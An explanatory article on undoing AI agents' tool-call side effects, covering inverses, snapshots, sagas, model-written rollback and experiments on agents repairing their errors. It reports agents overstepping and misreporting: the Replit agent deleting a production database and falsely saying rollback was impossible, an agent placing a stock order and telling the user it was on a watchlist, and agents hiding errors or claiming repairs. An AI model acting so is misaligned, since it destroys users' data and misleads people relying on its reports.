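# Undoing what AI agents do on computer systems: declared inverse operations and model-generated rollback

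## What it means to undo an agent's action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tool calls. Each call is a request to one piece of software to perform a named operation with given arguments, such as moving a folder from an old path to a new one. Some calls only read data, while others change something outside the program, in a file system, a mailbox, a database or a cloud account. These changes are the agent's side effects. Undoing an action means removing its side effects, or getting as close to that as the affected system allows.

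An invented example shows how much actions differ in this respect. A manager at a small engineering firm tells an agent to close the Alder project, and the agent makes six tool calls:

- It moves the folder `projects/alder` to `archive/alder`.
- It edits `settings.yaml`, a file that all the firm's projects share, and changes Alder's backup retention from 90 days to 0.
- It archives the mail thread "Alder weekly", which takes the thread out of the manager's inbox.
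- It sends the client and the project team a notice that the project has ended.
- It revokes the editing rights of Marta, a colleague, in the project's shared workspace.
- It deletes `alder-data`, a storage volume (a virtual disk in the firm's cloud account) with two years of measurements on it.

An hour later the manager realises she meant only the first phase of Alder. Meanwhile Tomas, who runs another project, has changed his own line in the settings file. The manager wants everything back as it was, but Tomas wants to keep his edit.

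### Inverse, snapshot, compensation, or nothing

An inverse operation, such as moving the folder back to `projects/alder`, returns the affected state to what it was before the action. A snapshot is a copy of a whole file, disk or environment, and restoring it brings back the entire copy, regardless of what has changed since. Compensation is a further action, such as a refund after a purchase, that reaches an acceptable state without restoring the original one. Some actions cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

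Colombo and Pace note in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a 2011 survey of error recovery, that snapshots take up a lot of storage, while undoing recorded actions with inverse operations requires knowing how to reverse each one.

The six actions sort roughly like this:

| Action | Candidate undo | Kind | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move the folder | Move it back | Inverse operation | The move overwrote nothing, and the old path is still free |
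| Edit the settings file | Write 90 back, or restore the old file | Inverse operation or snapshot | A saved copy of the old value or the old file |
| Archive the thread | Return it to the inbox | Inverse operation | A record of which messages were in the inbox |
| Send the notice | Send a correction | Compensation | The correction reaches the same people |
| Revoke Marta's rights | Grant the same role again | Inverse operation, for the permission record only | A record of the old role, and the right to grant it |
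| Delete the volume | Create a new volume from a snapshot | Snapshot; otherwise no undo | A snapshot exists and is recent enough |

Researchers disagree about two of these rows. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, count a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agent actions into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible", and put deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in the irreversible class even if someone can still delete the stored message. Both descriptions fit the Alder notice, because a correction can repair the client's plans but can't change the fact that the client has read the notice.

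The other disputed row is Marta's access. Waghmare and Sufi class access changes as hard to recover, although a permission is much like a database flag, and Zhai and colleagues give setting and unsetting a flag as an example of an exactly reversible pair. Granting the role again restores the permission record but does not make up for the hour in which Marta could not work, and an agent allowed to revoke roles may not be allowed to grant them. Waghmare and Sufi concede that their classification is somewhat blunt, because the "hard to recover" class combines a blanket rule for access and availability with actions whose recovery needs a human.

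### The condition for an exact undo

Write s for the state of the system just before the action, a for the action and u for the proposed undo, and treat a and u as functions that take one state to another. Then u undoes a in state s if

u(a(s)) = s on a stated part of the state.

The undo u may consist of several steps. According to the summary in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an action is reversible in classical planning research if some sequence of actions restores the initial state.

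The condition is defined for a particular state s. Zhai and colleagues use a stronger definition, in which an action followed by its inverse changes nothing from any starting state, and they give creating and deleting a file as an example. That pair satisfies the condition when no file of that name existed before. But if the "create" call silently overwrote an older file, deleting the new one does not bring the older one back. Anyone who declares two operations to be inverses therefore has to name the state in which the pairing holds.

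Also, u cannot always restore the original state by itself. Suppose that an action a takes two different starting states, s₁ and s₂, to the same result. Then u(a(s₁)) and u(a(s₂)) are the same state, which can match at most one of the two originals. In the settings edit, Alder's backup retention ends at 0 whether it started at 90 days or 365, so an undo cannot determine from the edited file which number to write. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, usually from prior-state capture, which means saving, before the action, what the inverse operation will need. Deleting the volume is the extreme case, because the result is the same whatever the disk contained.

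Even a u that satisfies the condition may be impossible to carry out in practice. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full. The person or agent doing the undo must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first requirement without giving anyone the authority to restore the recorded state.

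### Why the stated part matters

No undo restores everything. Afterward, the clock shows a later time, log files are longer, and the same bytes may be stored in a different place on the disk. A claim that an undo is exact therefore means little without a list of what "the state" includes.

In their recovery experiments with Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, Waghmare and Sufi compare the latest commit on the branch, the staging area (changes marked for the next commit), the working files and the markers Git keeps during an unfinished merge. They ignore Git's private log of past branch positions, orphaned objects and timestamps. For SQLite, a small database engine, they compare the table definitions and rows but ignore the layout of the database file.

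Whether an undo counts as exact depends on which parts of the system's state are checked. When they undid a commit by the documented method, a "soft reset", while a merge was pending, the reset restored the branch, the staging area and the files but not the merge markers. If they had not checked the markers, the same reset would have passed as an exact undo. They tested this on only two small fixtures, but one counterexample is enough to disprove an unconditional claim.

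Whether an undo counts as an inverse or as compensation also depends on which part of the system's state it is stated to restore. Colombo and Pace give the example of a bank transfer followed by a transfer back. Even without a fee, the account's history shows two entries that it would not have if no transfer had been made. The return transfer is therefore an inverse if only the balance has to be restored, but compensation if the history does too. Kang and colleagues effectively include the history, because they list an audit-trail entry, along with a cancellation fee, as a loss that compensation can leave behind.

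If the list is too short, an undo can count as successful while real damage remains, but a list that is too long makes every undo fail. For the Alder folder, a sensible list would probably contain the path, file contents and sharing permissions, but not the last access time.

### When someone else has changed things since

The condition assumes that the undo comes straight after the action. In the Alder case, Tomas has edited the settings file in between. If his edit is c, the system is now in state c(a(s)). Restoring a snapshot of the file would bring back s, which satisfies the condition as written but erases Tomas's edit.

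The firm wants the state that would exist if Tomas had made his edit and the agent had done nothing, which is c(s). Database theory had this criterion by 1990. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz require that, when no other transaction has intervened, a compensating transaction cancel the original exactly. When other transactions have intervened, they call the outcome "sound" if the final state equals the one those transactions would have produced alone.

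They also prove that this works if u and c commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, and u restores everything that c reads. In that case, u(c(a(s))) = c(u(a(s))) = c(s). Writing 90 back to Alder's line commutes with Tomas's edit to his own line, but restoring the whole old file does not.

An undo can be unsound even when it reverses the intended action. In an example from the same paper, a flight has 100 seats, of which 95 are taken, and the system has turned down 10 booking requests. One customer reserves 5 seats. Another then asks for 3, and the system refuses because the flight is full. The first customer cancels, leaving 95 seats taken and 11 refusals. Without the first booking, there would have been 98 seats taken and 10 refusals. The cancellation removed the reservation, but the system had already refused the second request because of it. Korth and his co-authors consider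 this outcome unsound by their definition but intuitively acceptable, and an undo can probably do little better once other people have acted on a mistake.

Waghmare and Sufi also observed the snapshot problem in a database. They had a tool create a table, inserted a row on behalf of a later user, and then undid the creation by dropping the table. This returned the database to exactly how it looked before the agent acted, but it also deleted the later user's row.

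### From database rollback to sagas

Databases offer a much cleaner undo for work that they have not yet made permanent. A transaction groups several operations so that they take effect together or not at all. While it is open, the database typically logs the old values and prevents other transactions from reading the new ones. If something goes wrong, a rollback restores the old values and leaves no trace of the work or its reversal. Committing the transaction makes the work permanent, so it can no longer be rolled back. Colombo and Pace explain that the system then discards the save points it could have returned to.

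This scheme works badly for long tasks, because a transaction that stays open for hours holds records that shorter ones are waiting for. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting the long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database system guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating transactions run to amend the partial execution.

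Colombo and Pace illustrate the method with an online bookshop. The shop reduces its stock count, packs the books while charging the customer, and then arranges a courier. Its programmers specify a compensation for each step in advance: unpacking the books, refunding the customer, and, for the stock reduction, increasing the count and emailing the customer. As each step succeeds, the system stores the matching compensation. If the courier booking fails, the system runs the stored compensations in reverse order, and if one of those fails too, it alerts a human operator.

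The reverse order follows from the condition above. After two actions, the state is a₂(a₁(s)). Applying u₂ gives a₁(s), which is the state u₁ needs to start from. Running u₁ first would apply it to a state it was not designed for.

As with sagas, agents' actions mostly have to be undone after they are committed. The SQLite tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested committed each update before it returned a reply, so a later rollback command had no open transaction to cancel. A moved folder or a sent notice was never part of a transaction. Writers on agents often use "rollback" loosely for any attempt to return to an earlier state, as in "model-generated rollback."

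### Where the undo comes from

One source of u is a declared catalogue, a closed list fixed before the agent runs. It lists actions, their inverse operations, and the conditions under which those inverses work. This applies the saga approach to tool calls. In Kang and colleagues' system, a human curator writes down how actions and inverses are related for each tool that changes something. The system does not use relations drafted by a language model until they have gone through a promotion step.

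The other source is model-generated rollback, in which the language model works out the steps, usually after the error. SagaLLM, an earlier system that Kang and colleagues describe, falls somewhere between the two sources. A model writes the compensations before the workflow starts, so the undo exists in advance but no person has declared it.

Two incidents from July 2025 show why the choice matters. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recounts how an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's production database and then told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. In the other, Google's Gemini CLI agent lost a user's files by moving them into a folder it had failed to create, and it could not reverse the moves. Vanlightly infers that the faults that cause such an error can also spoil the repair, and that recovery may have to be handled outside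 the agent. These two user reports show that this happens, but they are too few to establish how often.

Whether an action can be undone does not depend on whether the undo comes from a catalogue of declared inverses or from a model. Zhai and colleagues state as a proposition that the cost of compensating for an action, and the impossibility of reversing some actions, are properties of the actions themselves that no better planner or model can remove. Their proof is short because the result follows almost directly from how they define the classes of action, so the proposition is more a clarification than a discovery. A catalogue and a model can still differ in how reliably they find the right undo operation where one exists.

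There is little research on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 27 (about 6 per cent) include a rollback mechanism of any kind, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. The survey centres on memory and does not cover all agent research, so the percentage does not apply to agents that edit files or send mail.

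The 27 works also mix three things: reverting a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. Only the last two would help the manager of the Alder project. Ding and colleagues consider 27 "almost certainly an overcount" of the works that undo outside effects. None of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds, how much is lost, or how much time and computation it takes.

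## Rollback written by the model

If the firm in the Alder example has no catalogue of inverse operations, the language model has to work out the rollback itself when the manager tells the agent that something has gone wrong. It must identify the mistaken action, infer what that action changed, choose calls that reverse the change, fill in their arguments, run them, and report the result.

### How each step can fail

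Software rarely helps an agent notice its own error. When the agent set Alder's backup retention to 0, the write succeeded, so the reply reported success. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a phone company's agent enables roaming on the wrong line and gets a success message. In most earlier tests of recovery, the experimenters planted the faults, which are easier to spot because a call fails or, as in *UndoBench* (2026), its reply never arrives.

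To infer what changed, the model needs a correct account of what has already happened, and it can lose track of this even when it has the record. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gave several models a planning problem about guests travelling to a wedding. One guest, Pat, had reached the airport by 12:40, but when a traffic alert came at 1:00, DeepSeek R1 wrote a new plan in which Pat was only just setting out for the airport. An agent that makes the same mistake about its own tool calls may reverse a change it never made or overlook one it did make.

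A model can mistake the obvious opposite of a call for its inverse. In one of Dokme and colleagues' test environments, a trading program can mark an order as cancelled but cannot remove it from the order book, so cancelling an order does not fully undo placing it. A model can also conclude that no inverse exists when one does.

A model can choose the right call to undo an action and still do harm by giving it the wrong arguments. To restore Alder's retention setting, the model needs the previous value, 90, which it can only guess unless the agent read the settings file before writing to it. *GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model needs to know more than that deleting a Slack message reverses sending one, because the delete call may also need the number of messages to delete.

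When the agent runs the reversing calls, one may succeed and the next fail, or a call may overwrite somebody else's later work, as restoring the whole settings file would overwrite Tomas's edit. The agent then usually carries on with its task and may repeat the original error. In its report, it may claim a repair it didn't make or leave out the error.

### What the model decides in three designs

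Patil and colleagues built GoEx, a research prototype that carries out actions chosen by a language model. Its design is based on the idea that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that performs it. After the agent acts, the user must check the result and ask for a reversal if it is wrong. For calls to web services, GoEx then looks in a table of known reversals and prompts the model to write one only if the table has no match. Developers decide how close a match has to be. For some calls the name is enough, while for others every argument must also match.

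GoEx records whether a reversal written by the model worked, so that later runs can use the result. Patil and colleagues concede that this gives "no guarantees" and say they allow the model "to be wrong at most once". One wrong reversal may be tolerable for a chat message, but not for the deletion of `alder-data`. Developers who need a guarantee can fill the table in advance and restrict the agent to the calls in it, which turns GoEx into a declared catalogue.

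For databases and files, the user can choose between a reversal written by the model and a version-based undo. The version-based undo holds a database transaction open until the user approves the change, and uses Git to restore files. If the user chooses the model's reversal, GoEx first tests it in an isolated container. Copying a whole database would take too many resources, so the model generates a small one with the same table definitions, and GoEx runs the action and the proposed undo on that.

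This database test has a weakness because the same model writes both the undo and the test data. If the model wrongly assumes that Alder's retention used to be 30 days, it may put 30 into the miniature database, and an undo that writes 30 will pass. The file test is stronger because GoEx runs it on a copy of the real directory, but the model still writes the test, which may compare only file names.

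Chang and Geng's SagaLLM plans how to undo each action before carrying out any of them. Their main example is a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and the flight home. A language model drafts itineraries and the user picks one. The system then pairs each booking with a compensation, such as cancelling the room under the hotel's policy. As the bookings go through, it stores their inputs, results, confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines outside the model's context. It also stores a graph of which bookings depend on which. If a booking fails, the system uses the graph to choose which compensations to run and takes their inputs from the stored record. The model then replans the affected part of the trip.

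It is less clear who or what wrote SagaLLM's compensations. Kang and colleagues attribute them to a language model, but Chang and Geng list them in the specification of the travel example, beside the checks that each booking must pass, without stating their source. Either way, the compensations exist before the failure, so SagaLLM does not show a model devising an undo afterwards.

Chang and Geng's experiments also don't measure whether compensations work. They ran four planning problems in March 2025, with no live bookings to cancel, and "rolling back" meant returning the people in a schedule to their last recorded position. Their table shows that OpenAI's o1 model, like SagaLLM, got everyone to the wedding before the 3:00 photographs, yet they write that only SagaLLM handled that problem's traffic alert correctly. They call o1's plan feasible but coarse. The experiments do support keeping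 a record outside the model, since several models lost track of constraints and past events when replanning.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that repairs failures in cloud services running on Kubernetes, a program for managing software across many machines. Separate agents detect a failure, diagnose it and run commands to fix it, in batches of at most 20. If the failure is more severe after a batch than before it, or the whole service has crashed, an "undo agent" reverses the batch. Severity is a weighted sum of active alerts, breaches of service agreements and unhealthy machines. In one example, a repair shuts a service down, installs a faulty version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

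The undo agent in STRATUS follows a fixed procedure and does not work out how to reverse commands itself. As each command runs, the system puts it on a stack with the recorded state of the object it affects. To roll back, the undo agent takes the commands off in reverse order and restores the recorded states. Chen and colleagues write that it "mechanically walks over the stack" and is "arguably not intelligent". The model chooses the repair commands, but STRATUS either rejects an action that has no undo operator or replaces it with one that has. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues are also exploring a version in which the model would choose which actions on the stack to undo.

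Chen and colleagues prove that a failed repair by STRATUS never leaves the service visibly worse than the agents found it. The proof assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly and that no other agent changes the system meanwhile. It also covers only what the severity score measures. For example, setting a backup retention to 0 would raise no alert, so the system would keep the change. On two sets of benchmark problems, STRATUS repaired failures at least 1.5 times as often as earlier systems, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its ability to undo and retry. Because the undo is mechanical, this result supports recorded inverses but isn't evidence about undos written by a model.

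None of the three designs shows how often a model succeeds when it has to write the rollback itself. Ding and colleagues found that the wider literature doesn't show this either.

### An experiment with 129 errors

Dokme and colleagues measured this capability on errors that agents had made by themselves. Ten open-weight models attempted 487 tasks in three simulated environments. In τ²-bench, the agent serves customers of a phone company or a bank, with another model playing the customer. In BFCL, it handles a scripted series of requests that change the state of various programs, and in AppWorld it does tasks in personal apps. The attempts produced 4,568 usable runs, in which a program compared each change of state with the task's reference solution and flagged 1,886 possible errors. Dokme and colleagues selected 129 of these: 38 from τ²-bench, 37 from BFCL and 54 from AppWorld.

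For each error they saved the environment as it stood immediately afterwards, along with the conversation up to that point. Twelve models then resumed from the same saved states, usually inheriting an error that a different model had made. Each model faced each error under four levels of help:

- no help at all;
- a one-sentence notice that an earlier action was a mistake;
- a notice that also named the action;
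- a repair plan describing what the action had changed, a tested way to undo it where one was known, and when to involve the user.

Two of the twelve models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, are hosted, so users can reach them only through the company's servers. These two ran only on the τ²-bench and BFCL errors. The experiment had 5,760 continuations in all, one for each combination of model, error and level of help.

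Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues labelled each error by whether a fix exists. For 57 errors, they showed that one does by carrying it out on the saved state with permitted actions. For 15, they proved from the environment's code that no available operation could produce the required state. They labelled the other 57 unknown because they found neither a fix nor a proof that none exists.

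One of the 15 comes from the trading program. A user asked the agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function then, so it ordered a share and told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. The program can cancel the order, but the entry stays in the order book and the order counter never goes down. Most customers would probably accept a cancelled order. The error is unfixable only because the order book is part of the state to be restored.

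An error counts as corrected if its effect is gone when the run ends. For a complete recovery, the agent must also finish the original task and leave protected data intact. If there is a customer, the agent must also meet the customer's goal, follow company policy, disclose the error and make no false claims.

### Correction and complete recovery

The table gives the percentage of runs in which a model corrected the error, followed by the percentage in which it recovered completely.

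| Model | Runs per level of help | No help | Notice | Action named | Repair plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 75 | 21 / 16 | 21 / 15 | 27 / 16 | 43 / 27 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 128 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 16 / 12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 129 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 14 / 3 |
| All 12 models | 1,437 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 11 / 5 |

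Without help, the twelve models corrected the error in 28 of 1,437 runs. GPT-6.1-sol made 16 of those corrections. The other eleven models made 12 in 1,362 runs, or just under 1 per cent.

Failure to notice the error explains little of this. Notifying the models that an action was a mistake raised the number of corrections only from 28 to 33, and naming the wrong action left it at 33. Providing a repair plan raised it to 151. Most models therefore seem to have trouble working out what to do about a wrong call, even when they know it was wrong. However, the notice contains no request for a repair, whereas the plan includes guidance on making one. Some models may have read the notice and continued with the task, so the increase to 151 probably reflects the instruction to make a repair as well as the information about how to do it.

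Models often corrected the error but left the rest of the task unfinished. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 τ²-bench errors but never recovered completely, because the customer's goal remained unmet each time. In BFCL, where there is no customer to inform, 35 of the 72 corrections made with a plan still left the task unfinished.

An agent can also complete its task without repairing the error. In AppWorld, 84 runs passed the task's own test, but 40 of them left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

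### When a fix is known to exist

The overall rates include errors that no agent could have fixed, so the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix are a fairer test. Of these, 37 are in τ²-bench and BFCL. GPT-6.1-sol with a plan corrected 81 per cent of those 37 and completely recovered from 54 per cent, while six of the twelve models recovered from fewer than 10 per cent. Twelve of the 57 errors were not corrected by any model at any level of help.

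Some kinds of damage were harder to repair than others. On BFCL errors with a demonstrated fix, models given a plan reversed an unwanted change elsewhere in the system in 57 of 156 runs, but corrected a wrong value in only 2 of 24, a figure based on just two errors. In AppWorld, they restored a deleted record in 2 of 60 runs. This may be partly because correcting a value or recreating a record requires knowing what belongs there, and Dokme and colleagues left corrective values out of the plans if they appeared only in the reference solution.

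In another experiment, the ten open-weight models received the exact corrective calls, including arguments, for 18 of the BFCL errors. Each model still had to run the calls and continue with the task. Compared with an ordinary plan, this raised the correction rate by 14.4 percentage points, or 26 more runs out of 180. Complete recovery rose by only 3.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.2 to 8.2, so the true effect may be zero. Choosing the calls and filling in their arguments is evidently hard for these models, but supplying the completed calls does not ensure that they finish the task.

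Dokme and colleagues also had the test software, rather than the model, run the corrective calls for the same 18 errors and add them to the history that the model saw. The model then undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs, and 17 runs ended with it undone.

In 13 of the 84 BFCL runs in which a model with a plan corrected the error, the model also later reversed its correction. Ten of those 13 runs used open-weight models, and in all ten the reversal followed actions that the user had not requested. Restoring the right state is therefore not enough if the same agent keeps working afterward, even when something other than the model carries out the undo.

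Dokme and colleagues traced 30 of the BFCL errors state by state through the original runs. In nine cases, a fix was possible just before the erroneous call and impossible just after it, so acting sooner after the call would not have helped. Fourteen errors were still fixable at the end of the run, and the remaining seven cases are unclear. The researchers found no error that was fixable at first and provably became unfixable later in the run.

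### What the agent tells the user

On the 18 τ²-bench errors with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74 per cent of its runs without a plan. No other model did so in more than 6 per cent, although in two thirds of these runs the model had received a notice or the name of the wrong action. With a plan, several models told the customer about the error but did not fix it. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b told the customer in 61 per cent of its runs but did not correct any of the errors.

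The rate of complete recovery also depends on whether an agent may correct an error before explaining it. Dokme and colleagues allow this because the correction restores the customer's own state and asking takes an extra turn. They also report results under a stricter rule that requires the agent to describe the error and get the customer's agreement first. GPT-6.1-sol tried to correct the same 18 errors three times each, for 54 runs at each level of help. Without help, it recovered completely in 20 runs under the main rule and 9 under the stricter one. When it was told which action was wrong, the figures were 32 and 2. When it was given the plan, which tells the agent to ask first, the rules made almost no difference, with 44 complete recoveries under the main rule and 43 under the stricter one. The results under the stricter rule are the relevant ones for a company that does not want agents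 changing a customer's account a second time without permission.

An agent can also be wrong about whether recovery is possible. The Replit agent told a user that his deleted database could not be rolled back, but he was able to run the rollback. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could still recover. In their experiment, Dokme and colleagues counted an error as unfixable only if the environment's code ruled out a fix, rather than relying on a model's judgement.

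### How far these rates carry

The main experiment ran each model once per error and level of help, so chance may have affected any single rate. Repeated runs support the general pattern. GPT-6.1-sol tried each of the 18 τ²-bench errors that have a demonstrated fix three times without help and three times with a plan. It corrected the error in 27 of 54 runs without help and 49 of 54 with a plan. On the 19 such errors in BFCL, it succeeded in 14 of 57 runs without help and 42 of 57 with a plan.

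The 75 errors that the hosted models faced include all 15 unfixable ones, so GPT-6.1-sol could have corrected at most 80 per cent of them. With a plan, it corrected 43 per cent. The maximum may be lower than 80 per cent, because it is not known whether another 23 of the 75 errors can be fixed.

The main experiment included only two hosted models, both from the same company. Dokme and colleagues ran GPT-6.1-sol with low reasoning effort, meaning it did little intermediate thinking before acting, and turned reasoning off for GPT-5.4-mini. They also limited or disabled reasoning for several open-weight models. More reasoning might well raise the rates, but this experiment cannot show by how much.

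The models were also mostly repairing errors they had not made. Starting every model from the same state makes the comparison fair, but an agent may find it easier or harder to repair damage from its own run. Dokme and colleagues chose the 129 errors to cover different kinds of damage, so the set does not show how often agents make such errors.

### Errors that agents do recover from

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports much more favourable results. The study examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents that operate desktop programs and websites. Two language models labelled the errors, and a panel of three researchers checked every label. Of the 1,403 errors found, the agents recovered from 725 without outside help. The recovery rate was 54.8 per cent on desktop tasks and 32.8 per cent on Web tasks. The recoveries that could be timed took a median of two steps on the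 desktop and three on the Web.

These figures are compatible with the 2 per cent that Dokme and colleagues found, because the two studies define errors and recoveries differently. In one example from Duan and colleagues, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem on the next step and later reopened the airline's site to try again. The mistake was visible on the screen, and nothing in anyone's account had changed. In another example, an agent keeps switching between two product pages although it already knows which product meets the requirements. It recovers by choosing that product and has nothing to undo.

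Duan and colleagues count an error as recovered once the error, or the obstacle it caused, is resolved. Rolling back the change and finding another valid path to the goal both count. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, they could not identify a point at which the agent recognised its error. By contrast, every error in Dokme and colleagues' set is a wrong change to stored data, and the data stays wrong until someone repairs it.

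The more favourable study is therefore weak evidence of how often a model can roll back a harmful action. Its desktop tasks include editing documents and spreadsheets, where an error can leave a lasting change, but the 54.8 per cent figure combines such errors with stray clicks and wasted steps. The study does show that agents often notice errors quickly when the next screen displays them. Where the moment of recognition could be identified, it was typically about one step after the error.

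Newer models also seem to recover from their own errors more often. On the desktop tasks where all three tested models made errors, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8 per cent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4 per cent. Both date from 2025, so more recent models may do better.

Recovering from only some of the errors in a run appears to help little. Agents completed the task in 60.0 per cent of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0 per cent where they recovered from some, and 20.6 per cent where they recovered from none. Differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap, since an agent is more likely both to fix its errors and to finish when the task is simple.

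## What an entry in a declared catalogue contains

A declared catalogue is written before the agent runs, so nobody has to work out how to undo an action after an error. The shortest possible entry is a pair of names, such as `cancel_flight` for `book_flight`. Many actions require more than a pair because they destroy information that the reverse command needs.

### Why an inverse needs saved information

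As the edit to Alder's settings showed, an undo cannot always work out the earlier state from the later one. It then also needs some information w, saved before the action:

u(a(s), w) = s

For this to work, w must differ between any two earlier states that the action a would make identical. If a turns N earlier states into the same later one, telling them apart takes at least log₂ N bits, so w grows with the amount of information a destroys. If N is 1, a destroys nothing and w can be empty.

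A tool such as `write_file(path, text)` replaces whatever is at the path. After an agent writes "closed" to `notes.txt`, the file contains only that word, whether it used to contain "open" or a ten-page report, or did not exist. The undo therefore needs a saved record of whether the file existed and, if so, what it contained. If the file did not exist, the undo deletes the new one. Otherwise it writes the old contents back. Appending text is much easier to reverse because the old text is still there. The undo only has to cut off as many characters as the agent added, and it can get that number from the call's arguments.

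Permissions work the same way. Suppose Marta could have been a viewer, commenter or editor in the shared workspace, or had no role. `revoke(marta)` turns all four states into "no role", so w needs two bits. The opposite command, `grant(marta, role)`, needs the old role as an argument.

Undoing a grant can also go wrong. If the agent makes Marta an editor when she already is one, the call succeeds and changes nothing. Revoking the role afterwards would take away a right she had before the agent acted. Only the role saved before the call shows that the correct undo is to do nothing.

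Waghmare and Sufi observed this kind of loss in Git. The command `git reset` takes a file out of the staging area, and `git add` puts it back. If the whole file had been staged, adding it again restored the staging area exactly. But if the programmer had staged one version and then kept editing, `git add` staged the newer version instead of the earlier one. In SQLite, the test program saved a row's old values before updating it, and a reverse update then restored the row.

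A system's own logs may not contain the information needed to undo an action. *Revoco*, an open-source package for undoing agents' actions, includes a catalogue of 91 entries for business software, cloud accounts, databases and files. In 39 of them, recovery is possible only because the package saves the prior state before the action. One is changing a supplier's bank account in SAP, a widely used accounting system. According to SAP support notes cited in Revoco's documentation, SAP's change log can mask fields that a firm has marked as sensitive and sometimes misses changes to bank details.

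*Revoco* is useful mainly as a worked example. Its maintainer has tested only the 14 entries for files, Git and the command line against a real system, and wrote the other 77 from vendors' documentation.

### The fields of an entry

Waghmare and Sufi recommend that a recovery record identify the affected state, the authority of whoever does the undo, the saved information, the recovery action and the conditions under which that action is valid. A record for a real tool needs a few more fields.

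An entry starts with the name of the action and a pattern for its arguments, since calls to the same tool can need different undos. Sometimes the entry also needs a condition on the system's configuration, because the arguments alone do not determine whether the action can be undone. *Revoco* documents an example in Amazon's S3 storage service, where the same delete call is recoverable if the storage container keeps old versions and permanent if it does not.

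The inverse may take several steps. To reverse a cleared payment in SAP, an accountant has to void the payment, reset the clearing and post a reversal, in that order. Some inverses also work only once. Nobody can reverse an SAP reversal document, so an undo made by mistake is permanent, and the entry should warn of this.

An entry also contains an input mapping, which specifies where each argument of the inverse comes from. To cancel a flight, the agent needs the confirmation number, which appears in the reply to the booking, not in the request. A wrong mapping can disable an undo without anyone noticing. *Revoco*'s maintainer had guessed the argument names of a tool called `insert_data`. When he imported real calls made by language models, they used different names, so the inverse could never have obtained its arguments.

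The entry also lists the prior state to capture, which is the w of the equation. A program can check this list. *Revoco*, for example, rejects a catalogue in which an inverse reads prior state that its entry does not list.

Preconditions are checked before the action and before the undo. The checks before the action confirm that an undo will be possible, for example that the S3 bucket keeps old versions. If one fails, the system can still ask a person whether to go ahead. The checks before the undo confirm that it is still safe, and the later-change guard belongs among them.

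The authority field lists the permissions that the inverse requires and, where necessary, a person who must approve it. Restoring a deleted user account also restores that user's access. If an administrator deleted the account because an attacker controlled it, the undo lets the attacker back in. *Revoco* therefore requires a person to confirm before any account is restored.

The time limit for undoing an action can be a number of hours or depend on an event. In Workday, a personnel system, a manager can rescind a pay change until payroll runs, and an SAP document can be reversed while its accounting period is open.

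Residue is whatever the undo leaves behind. When Waghmare and Sufi created an SQLite table that numbers its rows automatically and then dropped it, an empty internal table remained. That residue is trivial, but a correction in Workday can leave more serious residue, because it restores the right salary but also rewrites the history as if the salary had never been wrong.

Finally, an entry needs a test of whether the inverse worked. An inverse can return a success message without restoring anything, so the test has to check the affected state. *Revoco* runs "recovery drills", in which it performs an action on a disposable object, runs the inverse and compares the states before and after. All 11 file and Git inverses that it could drill restored the earlier state.

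### A complete entry for moving a folder

Here is an entry for an invented tool, `move(source, destination)`, which the agent in the Alder example might have used.

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Action and arguments | `move`, where `source` is a folder and both paths are on the same disk |
| Inverse | `move` |
| Input mapping | The inverse's `source` is the final path given in the tool's reply; its `destination` is the original `source` |
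| Prior state to capture | The folder's identification number on the disk, and its sharing permissions |
| Preconditions for the action | The source exists, the destination's parent folder exists, and the destination path is free |
| Preconditions for the undo | The folder at the new path has the captured number, the old path is free, and its parent folder exists |
| Authority | Permission to write in both parent folders |
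| Time limit | 30 days, after which the firm deletes the captured data |
| Residue | Log entries, and the effects of any program that failed because it could not find the folder |
| Test of success | The folder with the captured number is at the old path, the new path is free, and the permissions match the captured ones, apart from later changes by other people |

For Alder, the mapping produces `move("archive/alder", "projects/alder")`.

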